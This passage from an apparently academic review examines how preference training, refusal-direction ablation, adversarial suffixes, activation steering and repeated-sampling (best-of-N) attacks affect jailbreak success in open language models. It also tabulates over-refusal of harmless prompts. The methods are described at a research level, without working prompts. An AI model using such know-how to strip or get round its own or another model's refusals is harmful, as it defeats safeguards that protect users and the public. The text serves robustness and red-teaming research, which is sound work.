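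If refusal depends too much on one direction, a natural remedy is to train the model to refuse without it. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called DeepRefusal. They calculate one refusal direction in advance, then remove it at randomly chosen layers and tokens while fine-tuning the model on refusals. The training also includes recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues.

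For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate with the refusal direction removed fell from 92.5% to 0.2% (another run with the same settings gave 3.3%). For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 90.4% to only 36.9%. The Llama 3 model's score on a test of conversational quality also dropped, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Without the random removal, the model refused 20% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It refused 28.5% with the random removal and 49.5% when the direction was removed every time.

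DeepRefusal trains a model to withstand the loss of one refusal direction, while Coalson and Hong try to build several directions that can each produce refusals. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal, remove it along with those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without any of them. In the resulting version of Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a variant where each round of training removed only the newest direction, the rate rose to 97%, even though that model had also learned several directions that affect refusal.

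The ten directions are probably not ten working backups. The first five were active on harmful requests, while the last five were almost inactive on every kind of prompt tested. A fresh search also found a direction outside the original ten whose removal raised the success rate to 17%. The table shows attack success rates from Coalson and Hong's own tests, which included DeepRefusal:

| Model and direction removed | No extra training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed training |
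|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, average difference | 92.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, found by optimization | 93.0% | 37.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, average difference | 66.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, found by optimization | 63.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

DeepRefusal did better on Llama 2 than on Llama 3 here, the reverse of what Xie and colleagues reported. The two studies used different requests and somewhat different training, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. Both studies found that extra training can greatly reduce a model's dependence on one direction.

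Fail-closed training also helped against prompts. Across five models and six kinds of adversarial prompt, the average attack success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The best rival method reached 2.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Llama-3-8B answered fell from 98% to 92%, while Llama-2-7B's share fell from 72% to only 46%. When the tests fixed the opening of the reply, the Llama 3 model still complied more than 80% of the time, so spreading refusal across directions evidently doesn't make it deep in the sense of the previous section.

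### From internal edits to prompts

If removing one direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing, then refusal is a brittle safeguard against anyone who has the weights. Concluding that a short prompt can defeat it too requires assuming that some short prompt changes the activations in much the same way. Such a prompt may not exist, because an edit can produce activations that no text would.

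There is decent evidence that some adversarial prompts weaken the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. With the suffix added, the direction was about as weak on harmful requests as it normally is on harmless ones, while random suffixes of the same length left it strong. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. But this was a single suffix on a small model, and they selected it from 100 they had generated because it worked on many different requests.

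Coalson and Hong found the same pattern across six kinds of adversarial prompt, which weakened the refusal direction by up to 83%. They also tested whether this weakening is why the prompts work. In a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training, one kind of prompt succeeded 82% of the time and suppressed the direction by 96%. Restoring the direction during the reply cut the success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. This is the most direct evidence for the premise, but it isn't conclusive. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so it might have stopped these replies even if the prompt worked some other way.

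Prompts can also weaken some of the additional directions. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that would both weaken one of their independent directions and produce compliance. The suffixes weakened the direction, and they produced compliance 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction outright. Because the search also rewarded compliance directly, the weakening may account for only part of the success.

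If prompts and edits worked in the same way, a model trained to withstand the edit should also withstand the prompts. Xie and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary refusals, with and without randomly removing the direction:

| Test | Ordinary refusal training | With random removal of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed | 83.5% | 0.0% |
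| Request disguised as a coding task | 58.8% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmful opening fixed | 82.7% | 83.7% |

Protection against the edit carried over almost completely to requests disguised as code, but very little to suffixes and not at all to fixed openings. Some prompts therefore seem to exploit the same weakness as the edit, and others a different one. The suffix figures come from at most 100 requests, so the small improvement could be noise. The full version of DeepRefusal, which adds the recovery examples, reduced the suffix rate to 2%.

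Completely removing the refusal direction also gives little information about how much a prompt must change the activations to prevent a refusal. Suppose that a model refuses whenever its activations have a component above 2 along the refusal direction, and that each sentence of an adversarial prompt lowers the component by 1. If harmful requests normally produce a component of 5, three sentences are enough to stop the refusal. If further training raises the component to 10, the prompt needs eight sentences. Removing the direction sets the component to zero in both cases, so it would work equally well on both models even though one requires a much longer prompt.

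Training could also have the opposite effect, raising the component but making it more sensitive to each added sentence. This would be the internal counterpart of Wolf and colleagues' conjecture. The refusal experiments above don't settle whether this happens, because none compares the same model immediately before and after preference optimization. Such a comparison would have to measure how much of the component the model can lose before it complies, and how much each added sentence removes.

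## Suffix length and number of attempts as measures of difficulty

If Wolf and colleagues' conjecture is right, a model needs a shorter prompt to produce undesired behavior after preference optimization than before it. One test would be to compare the lengths of the adversarial suffixes that work before and after. Nobody seems to have done this, and the suffix lengths in published work mostly measure something else. The number of attempts is easier to compare, and it can be estimated from one study for a base model and its tuned version.

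### What suffix length measures

The theorem behind the conjecture gives a sufficient length for prompts made of text that the bad component would generate. An optimized suffix is different because the search keeps whatever tokens make a compliant reply more likely, often producing a string of unrelated fragments that no rude or malicious author would write.

Such a string can still be strong evidence in the theorem's terms, because only the ratio of the two components' probabilities matters. If the bad component gives it probability $10^{-60}$ and the good one $10^{-66}$, it adds 13.8 nats of evidence for the bad component, about as much as nine average sentences when $d$ = 1.5. But $d$ is an average over the text that the bad component usually generates, so one unusual string reveals almost nothing about $d$. A suffix may also work without favoring a bad component, such as by drawing attention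 away from the request, as Arditi and colleagues observed in a small model. If shorter suffixes worked after preference optimization, that would support the conjecture's prediction about prompt length, but not Wolf and colleagues' explanation for it.

Researchers also tend to fix the length of a suffix before the search begins and then report how often suffixes of that length succeed, so the length a study uses does not establish the minimum needed. Studies disagree on whether longer suffixes succeed more often, and *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that they succeeded less often on one model.

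Base models cause a further problem because they often comply without any suffix. When a plain request already works, the shortest sufficient suffix has length zero, so training cannot shorten it. Wolf and colleagues note that pretrained models take little effort to provoke, which is why their theory centers on models that have had training such as RLHF.

An average over all requests could therefore hide the effect the conjecture describes. Suppose a base model complies with 70 of 100 requests without a suffix and needs a two-token suffix for each of the other 30. After tuning, it needs six tokens for each of the 70 and one for each of the 30. The average length rises from 0.6 tokens to 4.5, even though training made 30 requests easier. Looking only at those 30 would introduce a different error, because the base model will have refused some of them by chance, and those would tend to look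 easier in a second test even without training.

A supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is a better starting point because it already refuses most harmful requests. The nearest evidence comes from a comparison of different models. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that preference-optimized models seemed robust to optimized suffixes, while models made safe by SFT alone were not. This favors the rival view that preference optimization makes the behavior harder to reach, but the models differed in more than their last stage of training.

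No published study appears to have measured the shortest working suffix on the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of one model. Such a study would have to lengthen the suffix step by step for each request, with the same search effort for every version. The results would still only be upper limits, because any search can miss a shorter suffix that works.

### Training on short suffixes

The most systematic work on suffix length is about adversarial training, a defense in which developers search for suffixes that jailbreak a model and then train it to refuse requests containing them. Finding long suffixes takes a lot of compute. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines how long the training suffixes must be to protect a model against longer ones.

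Their theory says that the necessary training length grows only with the square root of the length it has to withstand. They derive this for a much simpler system than a chatbot, a transformer with one layer and no nonlinear steps, which has to predict a number from $N$ example pairs in its prompt. The adversary appends $M$ further examples and may shift each of them by a limited amount. If $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of shifted examples in training and testing, and $d$ here is the number of dimensions of each example, the error under attack is at most of order

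$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

Only the last term depends on the adversary. It stays the same if $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ stays the same, so doubling the training length offsets a fourfold increase in test length. For example, training at length 10 and testing at length 25 gives the same ratio as training at length 20 and testing at length 100.

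This is an upper limit on the error, like the bound in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, so the true error could depend on the lengths differently. The proof also replaces the actual training objective with a simpler one that is never smaller. The shifted examples are only analogous to suffix tokens, because the adversary can move them continuously, while tokens must come from a fixed vocabulary.

Fu and colleagues then tested the idea on five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model with suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens and tested it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. When the test used the same search method as the training, the attack success rate rose with the predicted ratio in all five models (correlations above 0.7). Training with 20-token suffixes was enough to reduce the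 success rate by at least 30% at every test length. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

The correlations don't confirm the square root. Longer test suffixes raised the success rate and longer training suffixes lowered it, so many other ratios of the two lengths would also correlate with success. With other search methods, the pattern held in some models and not in others. For two of these methods, the inconsistency was mostly because training had brought success close to zero, leaving little variation to explain.

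The length of the suffixes used in training mattered less for adversarial prompts without a suffix. In Vicuna, the success rate of one such method fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training with 50-token ones. Another method's success rate fell from 76% to zero after training with 20-token suffixes and remained zero with longer ones.

These experiments varied the defensive training given to finished chat models, which learned by imitating refusals rather than from preference comparisons. The experiments therefore can't show whether preference optimization shortens or lengthens the suffix an adversary needs. They are relevant to the earlier example, in which the effect of training faded as the adversarial prompt got longer. Protection in Fu and colleagues' models also weakened with length, but it extended to suffixes several times longer than any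 in training. Such fading can therefore be slow, at least when the training includes adversarial prompts.

### Barriers to a harmful reply

Counting attempts avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers can place a base model that complies half the time and a tuned model that complies once in a hundred attempts on the same scale, without choosing a suffix length.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, borrows a model from physics, in which a particle has to cross a barrier to get from one valley to another. The valleys here are safe and harmful replies. Each request has a baseline barrier $\alpha$, and each altered copy of the request, or variant, adds a random barrier $\eta$. The probability that one reply to that variant is harmful is

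$$p=e^{-\alpha-\eta/T},$$

with a maximum of one, where $T$ is the model's temperature setting. The random barriers for a request follow an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and very high ones are rare.

Suppose $\alpha = 2$, $T = 1$ and the random barriers average 4. A variant with the average barrier would succeed with probability $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%. But the average success rate over all variants is 2.7%, about eleven times higher, because the few variants with low barriers contribute most of the successes. Biroli summarizes a request by its effective barrier, the negative logarithm of this average rate, which is 3.6 in the example.

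Under the formula, someone who resends the same variant faces the same barrier every time, while someone who sends a new variant also draws a new random barrier. Biroli tested the formula by generating replies at five temperatures. As the formula requires, the baseline barrier stayed about the same while the random barrier's contribution shrank in proportion to $1/T$ as the temperature $T$ rose. Errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times larger with a version of the formula in which temperature affected both barriers.

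The comparison most relevant to preference optimization is between the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first two rows of the table give Biroli's estimates at $T$ = 1. The other rows follow from these estimates under the model's assumption that effective barriers are roughly normally distributed across requests.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average effective barrier | 0.72 | 4.40 |
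| Spread across requests (standard deviation) | 0.32 | 1.76 |
| Success rate per attempt, median request | 49% | 1.2% |
| Success rate, request two standard deviations easier | 92% | 41% |
| Success rate, request two standard deviations harder | 26% | 0.04% |
| Attempts for an even chance, median request | 2 | 57 |
| Attempts for an even chance, harder request | 3 | about 1,900 |

Tuning greatly raised the average barrier and made the outcome depend far more on the request. An easy request succeeds three or four times as often as a hard one in the base model, but more than a thousand times as often in the Instruct model.

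The choice of variant also matters more in the Instruct model. For a typical request, the random barriers average about 0.13 in the base model and 8.1 in the Instruct model. Almost all variants do about equally well on the base model, but a few account for most of the successes on the Instruct model. A user would experience this as brittleness, because the same request fails many times and then works after a seemingly meaningless change.

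This greater sensitivity resembles what the conjecture describes, but it didn't make harmful replies easier to obtain. The baseline barrier caps any variant's success rate at about 57% for a typical request in the base model and 12% in the Instruct model. Under the fitted distributions, roughly 70% of requests to the base model could have a variant that works at least half the time, and so counts as a trigger, compared with 13% for the Instruct model.

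### How far to trust the comparison

Biroli made the variants by adding random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the request's tokens inside the model. Someone who can only type a prompt could not do this. In a control experiment on a smaller Qwen model, Biroli scrambled letters in the request instead. The same kind of formula fit the results, but with different barriers. Biroli did not test paraphrases, and a well-chosen paraphrase could have a much lower barrier than random noise produces.

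Biroli set the noise strength separately for most models, aiming for a typical success rate of 1% to 5%, which makes differences in average barrier between model families hard to interpret. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B received the same noise strength, but the base version was tested on fewer requests (100 instead of 400) and fewer variants of each (40 instead of 100). A more important limitation is that the Instruct version has had SFT as well as preference optimization, so the rise in the barrier can't be attributed to preference optimization alone.

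The results also depended heavily on the judge. On the same replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the main judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. When Biroli labeled a sample by hand, 14% of the main judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching to the stricter judge raised the average barrier from 4.40 to 6.07, which lowers the typical success rate from 1.2% to 0.2%.

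Biroli did not rescore the base model, whose 49% rate is probably also inflated. If only 14% of its flagged replies were actually harmful, its rate would be about 7%, still about thirty times the stricter estimate for the Instruct version. The Instruct version's rate is therefore fairly certain to be lower, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Judge errors become more serious as attempts accumulate. On the 20 requests that the 3B model resisted best, nearly all of the main judge's flags were false, and these false flags occurred on about 1.4% of replies. That error rate would barely affect a single-attempt test, but it gives someone who sends such a request 50 times an even chance of seeing at least one false success.

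Biroli also suggests that different kinds of preference training may create different barriers. Llama 3.1 8B, which had DPO on fixed pairs, has a low baseline barrier (0.47) and high random barriers. Gemma 2 9B, which had reinforcement learning on its own responses, has a high baseline barrier (2.68) and low random barriers. Their average success rates were similar, partly because Biroli chose the noise to match them. But by the formula, the best variants of a typical request would succeed about 63% of the time on Llama and 7% on Gemma. Gemma behaves somewhat like the one-percent model described earlier, in which no variant works reliably, while Llama has triggers that a user who keeps trying can find by chance.

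This would matter a great deal if the training method caused it, because DPO would then leave more triggers than reinforcement learning at the same average rate. The evidence for that is weak, because the models come from different companies and the noise was more than five times stronger for Gemma. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the baseline barrier varied between 1.4 and 5.0 depending on the strength of the noise. Biroli leaves open how training determines the barriers.

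### Power laws in the number of attempts

The share of requests an attack breaks grows with the number of attempts, and how quickly it grows determines how much protection a low single-attempt success rate gives. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues sent many randomly altered copies of each request to several commercial models and counted a request as broken once any copy worked. The negative logarithm of the attack success rate fell roughly as a power law, $a\,n^{-b}$, in the number of attempts $n$. When most requests have been broken, this logarithm nearly equals the share still unbroken. With $b$ = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would then halve that share.

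The power law comes from averaging over requests that differ in difficulty. For a single request with success rate $p$, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual requests follow this formula.

Suppose that single-attempt success rates are spread evenly across requests between 0 and 1. On average, $1/(n+1)$ of the requests then survive $n$ attempts, or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every request instead had a success rate of 50%, which gives the same average rate, only 0.2% would survive nine attempts. More survive in the first case because the remaining requests are increasingly those with tiny success rates, which take many attempts to break.

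Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent $b$ appears if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ and, under mild conditions, only if it is. A small $b$ means that many requests have very low success rates. Their theory also explains an exception in Hughes and colleagues' data, the tuned version of Llama 3 8B, where success rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the attempts allowed, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the rise.

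A power law would let developers predict the effect of many attempts from a small test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, to the success rates of 159 requests. If the distribution's first parameter is $b$, the share of requests with no success after $n$ attempts falls as $n^{-b}$ for large $n$. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

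The simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its estimate, missed by 12 points. It fails because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero, which implies that further attempts would never succeed. On GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the true success rate after 1,000 altered copies was 92.6%. The simple method predicted 77.2%, and the fitted distribution predicted 89.4%.

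Biroli argues that the exponent is not fixed. If effective barriers are normally distributed, very low success rates are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent should keep rising with the number of attempts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100 and 0.89 at 3,000. At the 100-attempt exponent, making ten times as many attempts would cut the number of survivors to about a third. At the 3,000-attempt exponent, it would cut them to about an eighth. Extrapolating from the early exponent would therefore overestimate the model's resistance.

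The barrier model also predicted better over long ranges. When it was fitted to 100 variants per request and tested on up to 10,000, its predictions of the surviving share were off by a factor of about 1.2 for each of two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. But for one of the models, the two methods did equally well up to about 300 attempts. Feng and colleagues' good results at 1,000 attempts came from other models and other kinds of variant, so the dispute is partly about how far anyone needs to extrapolate.

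Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a third pattern. The surviving share fell as a power law without an adversarial prompt, and exponentially with an adversarial prompt that was strong relative to the model's safety training. In their theory, the decline is exponential when even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of a harmful reply.

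Biroli argues that such an exponential fall can come from the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once almost no others are left, the curve must follow that request's own exponential. When Biroli used larger subsets of the requests, the change to an exponential fall came later, which is consistent with this explanation. This result doesn't rule out Halder and colleagues' explanation for strong adversarial prompts, which Biroli did not test, but the two explanations are hard to distinguish with a small benchmark.

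### What the spread means for a patient user

The difference in spread between the two Qwen models affects how many requests would survive repeated attempts, which their average barriers don't show. The table gives the share that would survive every attempt, calculated from Biroli's estimates and assuming that each attempt uses a new variant. The last column assumes that every request to the Instruct model has the average barrier.

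| Attempts per request | Base | Instruct | Instruct without the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 77% | 88% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 37% | 29% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 7% | practically 0 |

The spread in barrier heights makes the Instruct model weaker against someone who tries a few times, because some requests have unusually low barriers, but stronger against someone who tries a thousand times, because others have unusually high ones. Biroli concludes that a developer facing very persistent adversaries may do better with uneven protection than with a uniform barrier of the same average height. That advice assumes that all requests are equally dangerous, and uneven protection would be a poor choice if the easy requests included the most dangerous ones.

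The base model is less resistant at every number of attempts in the table, but in other comparisons the ranking can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one method of altering requests did worse than another on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

### What a search changes in the replies

An attacker can divide effort between searching for a better prompt and sampling more replies. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured both on four open models. They kept the prompts from each stage of five kinds of search, generated many replies to each prompt, and had a judge model score every reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (maximally harmful).

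Tests with a single reply missed much of the risk. After a full suffix search, a version of Llama 2 7B with the recovery training that Qi and colleagues introduced gave a harmful reply to 4% of requests when the researchers drew one reply per request, but to 52% when they drew 50. The number of replies also affected rankings, with Gemma 3 1B looking more robust than Llama 3.1 8B at one reply per request and less robust at 50. Some of the increase may be judge error, since a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies would flag at least one of 50 harmless replies about 39% of the time.

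The scores fell into rough groups: refusals, incomplete or irrelevant compliant answers, and harmful answers. As the most effective search went on, refusals became rarer, but the other answers hardly became more harmful. Beyer and colleagues expected this from searches that aim only for a compliant opening, but they saw much the same result with a search that rewarded harmfulness directly, and they don't know why.

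This pattern fits a mixture of two components, one that refuses and one that answers. A prompt would change their weights but not the content of the answers, much as Theorem 1 assumes. The component that gains weight may simply answer whatever anyone asks, as a base model often does, so it need not be malicious.

If so, an optimized suffix mostly pays the cost of removing a refusal, and that cost hardly exists before tuning.

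## The same model before and after preference training

The most direct way to find out what preference training does is to test one model before and after it. Biroli, and separately Arora and colleagues, compared base models with instruct versions that had also had SFT, so neither comparison isolates preference training.

A fair comparison keeps the base model, the safety data, the test prompts and the judge the same. A version trained on more or better safety examples may be safer for that reason alone, and new prompts or a new judge can change the success rate even if the models behave alike. Testing Wolf and colleagues' conjecture also requires searching for prompts against each version separately, with equal effort. The comparisons below meet these conditions to different degrees.

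### Three base models and three kinds of training

As described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found a large fall in attack success after ORPO. They used the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Besides SFT and ORPO, they tried a version of SFT in which the example replies first explain why a request is safe or harmful.

Their 2,000 adversarial prompts came from the WildJailbreak collection, and their 420 plain and disguised requests came from StrongREJECT. They also used 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to see how often the models refused needlessly.

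| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
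| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

All three kinds of training made the attacks less successful. ORPO had the largest effect, though for Qwen its lead over SFT with reasoning on StrongREJECT is within the margin of error. ORPO also led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than SFT did in all three models, although the difference for Gemma is small, so it did not reduce attack success simply by making the models refuse more.

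ORPO's advantage was much smaller on WildJailbreak. For Llama, the overall odds of a successful attack were about 43 times lower after ORPO than after SFT on StrongREJECT, but only about three times lower on WildJailbreak. This pattern could arise if the effect of training faded as prompts became more adversarial, as in the earlier example. But fading alone doesn't support the conjecture, which requires some prompts to work better after preference training than before.

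These averages can't rule out such prompts. About 956 of the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts worked on Llama after SFT and 436 after ORPO. If some of the 436 had failed after SFT, ORPO made those prompts more effective while making most others less effective.

The data also differed, although Nguyen and colleagues describe them as matched. For SFT, they used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary instructions. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so they built a training set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, the larger dataset that the safety prompts came from. This set apparently did not include the ordinary instructions. The ORPO models were therefore trained on almost three times as many safety prompts.

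The narrower data may have reduced the ORPO models' general ability. On 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, Llama scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT (guessing would give 25%). A model that writes confused answers will also write fewer harmful ones. But Gemma scored about 45% after ORPO and gave almost no harmful replies, so lost ability is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The disguises that still worked varied by model. After SFT, Llama complied with 65% of the requests presented as role play, but after ORPO it refused nearly all of them. Qwen was most vulnerable to requests with altered letters, and one disguise of this kind accounted for 11 of the 16 StrongREJECT prompts that still worked after ORPO. This fits the diagnosis of mismatched generalization, since the safety data probably contained few requests in that form. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Janiak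 and colleagues in which ORPO had the weakest safety generalization. Someone searching for prompts that work against the ORPO models might therefore succeed more often than these fixed prompts did.

### What changed inside the models

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the models' refusal directions and found that each of the three kinds of training produced a direction different from the base model's and from the other two. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In these models, then, learning from explanations changed the direction more than learning from preferences did.

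To find out which components produce refusals, they replaced a component's activations on a harmful prompt with its activations on a harmless one and measured how far the model shifted from refusing to complying. An effect of 1 means a complete shift, and a negative effect means that the component had been reducing refusal. In Llama after SFT, the component with the strongest effect was an attention head, at −0.33. After ORPO, the same head's effect was only −0.15, and the influence on refusal was spread over the feed-forward parts of several layers, which process each token separately. In Gemma, many components had similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47, after both SFT and ORPO.

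Spreading refusal over many components could make it harder to disable, but this experiment doesn't test that. The earlier work on fail-closed training found that a model can have several mechanisms for refusal and still stop refusing when it loses one.

Steering gives a rough test of sensitivity. Nguyen and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction to its activations at a fixed strength and measured how far attack success fell. If preference training had made refusal more sensitive to internal changes, the same strength should have a larger effect after ORPO than after SFT. The results for Qwen on 250 WildJailbreak prompts are mixed:

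| Qwen version and layers steered | Attack success before steering | After steering | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, layers where the direction is strongest | 32.8% | 5.6% | 8.2 |
| ORPO, layers where the direction is strongest | 16.4% | 7.6% | 2.4 |
| SFT, layers with the most effect on refusal | 31.2% | 20.4% | 1.8 |
| ORPO, layers with the most effect on refusal | 18.8% | 8.4% | 2.5 |

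ORPO made the model less sensitive to steering when measured with one choice of layers and slightly more sensitive with the other. The large effect in the first row came with damage to the model, whose accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 59% to 30%. In Llama, steering at half the strength used for Qwen reduced that accuracy to zero after both SFT and ORPO, so the method could not be used to study refusal in Llama.

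Steering in the opposite direction is closer to what an adversary with the weights would do. In Gemma after ORPO, subtracting the direction reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 20.4%, but raised attack success only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen after SFT, subtracting it at the same nominal strength reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 63.6% to 44.0% and raised attack success from 31.2% to 39.6%. These results provide no evidence that refusal is especially easy to remove after ORPO. But the two models have different architectures, and Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals by removing the direction completely, which Nguyen and colleagues did not do.

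They conclude that none of the three kinds of training produced a refusal mechanism that is widely distributed, separate from general ability and easy to correct with small edits. A mechanism that is hard to correct is partly an advantage for anyone concerned about misuse of open weights, because an edit that lets a developer reduce needless refusals may also help someone else remove necessary ones.

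### When DPO follows supervised fine-tuning

ORPO started from base models, whereas developers usually apply preference training to a model that has already had SFT. A larger comparison suggests that this later stage can make a model less safe. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful requests. It reports that in most cases, SFT models were 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts with an additional DPO stage.

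The DPO model is easier to attack whether the percentages are percentage points or relative increases, but the size of the effect differs. If an SFT model complied with 30% of requests, an increase of 10 to 40 percentage points would put its DPO counterpart at 40% to 70%, while a relative increase of 10% to 40% would put it at only 33% to 42%.

Wang and colleagues used 12 kinds of attack. Most of them search for new prompts against the model under test, which makes the study more relevant to the conjecture than a test with fixed prompts. Five of these use the model's own gradients to find an adversarial suffix. Models trained on more text did better against simple attacks but not against advanced ones, so resistance to simple attacks didn't guarantee resistance to stronger ones.

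However, a higher attack success rate supports the conjecture only if the undesired behavior also became rarer when models were asked directly. Otherwise, DPO may have undone some of the earlier safety training. 37% of these models complied with more than half of the harmful requests when asked directly, so many had little protection to begin with.

Differences in preference data could explain why DPO and ORPO might have opposite effects. Nguyen and colleagues trained with ORPO on pairs about safety. General-purpose preference data mostly reward helpful answers, and a refusal is rarely the more helpful of two responses. If training rewards answering over refusing by the same amount on every prompt, the ideal solution adds a constant to the log-odds of answering, including on harmful requests.

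We can test this explanation on successive versions of one model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured three versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2, as reference points for a larger experiment. The first version was trained using SFT with many safety examples. The second added DPO on 378,301 pairs. None of the pairs came from a source labeled as safety data, although 14,534 reused prompts from the SFT safety data. The third added two stages of reinforcement learning, also without additional safety data.

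| Share of replies that an automated judge did not classify as refusals | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 24.8% | 38.7% | 42.8% |
| Plain harmful requests | 14.7% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| Harmless prompts | 55.7% | 69.3% | 70.0% |

After DPO, the odds of an answer were 1.9 times higher on adversarial prompts, 1.7 times higher on plain harmful requests and 1.8 times higher on harmless prompts. We would expect similar increases across the three groups if DPO mainly rewarded answering. The increase on plain harmful requests doesn't match the conjecture. Likelihood displacement can also make compliance more common, so it may have contributed.

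Chang and colleagues checked that the DPO stage accounts for the second version's behavior by repeating that stage on Ai2's SFT model. Their model's refusal rates were within one percentage point of those of Ai2's DPO model on all seven of their prompt collections.

They also measured how much the outcome depends on chance. Using their own copy of the SFT model, they ran DPO three times on the same pairs in different orders, and the refusal rate on WildJailbreak prompts varied from 46.6% to 52.9%. The increase of about 14 points in answers to adversarial prompts is larger than this 6.3-point spread. But if a study trains each version only once, a difference of a few points between SFT and DPO is weak evidence.

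Judge error is a more serious problem, because the judge mistook many refusals for answers. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of replies by hand, about 80 per model on average. After correction for the errors they found, the estimated answer rate across all kinds of prompt was 17.8% after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 50.7% after reinforcement learning. By these estimates, DPO changed very little and most of the increase came during reinforcement learning. The samples are too small to settle which stage was responsible, so the OLMo comparison is only moderate evidence that general-purpose DPO weakens refusal.

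Other experiments also suggest that the content of the preference data matters more than the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced harmful replies by using DPO to train on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. But training on pairs that favor refusal doesn't always increase refusals. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it reduced them through likelihood displacement.

The choice of safety examples for SFT can also have a large effect. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in their SFT data with an equal number from other public datasets, including the same number of refusals of harmful prompts, and left the DPO stage unchanged. The share of replies to adversarial prompts that the judge counted as answers fell from 49% to 25%.

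This drop is about as large as the difference between SFT and ORPO on WildJailbreak in Nguyen and colleagues' Llama models, so much of ORPO's apparent advantage could come from its data. However, the two experiments used different models and judges.

### Weaknesses inherited from pretraining

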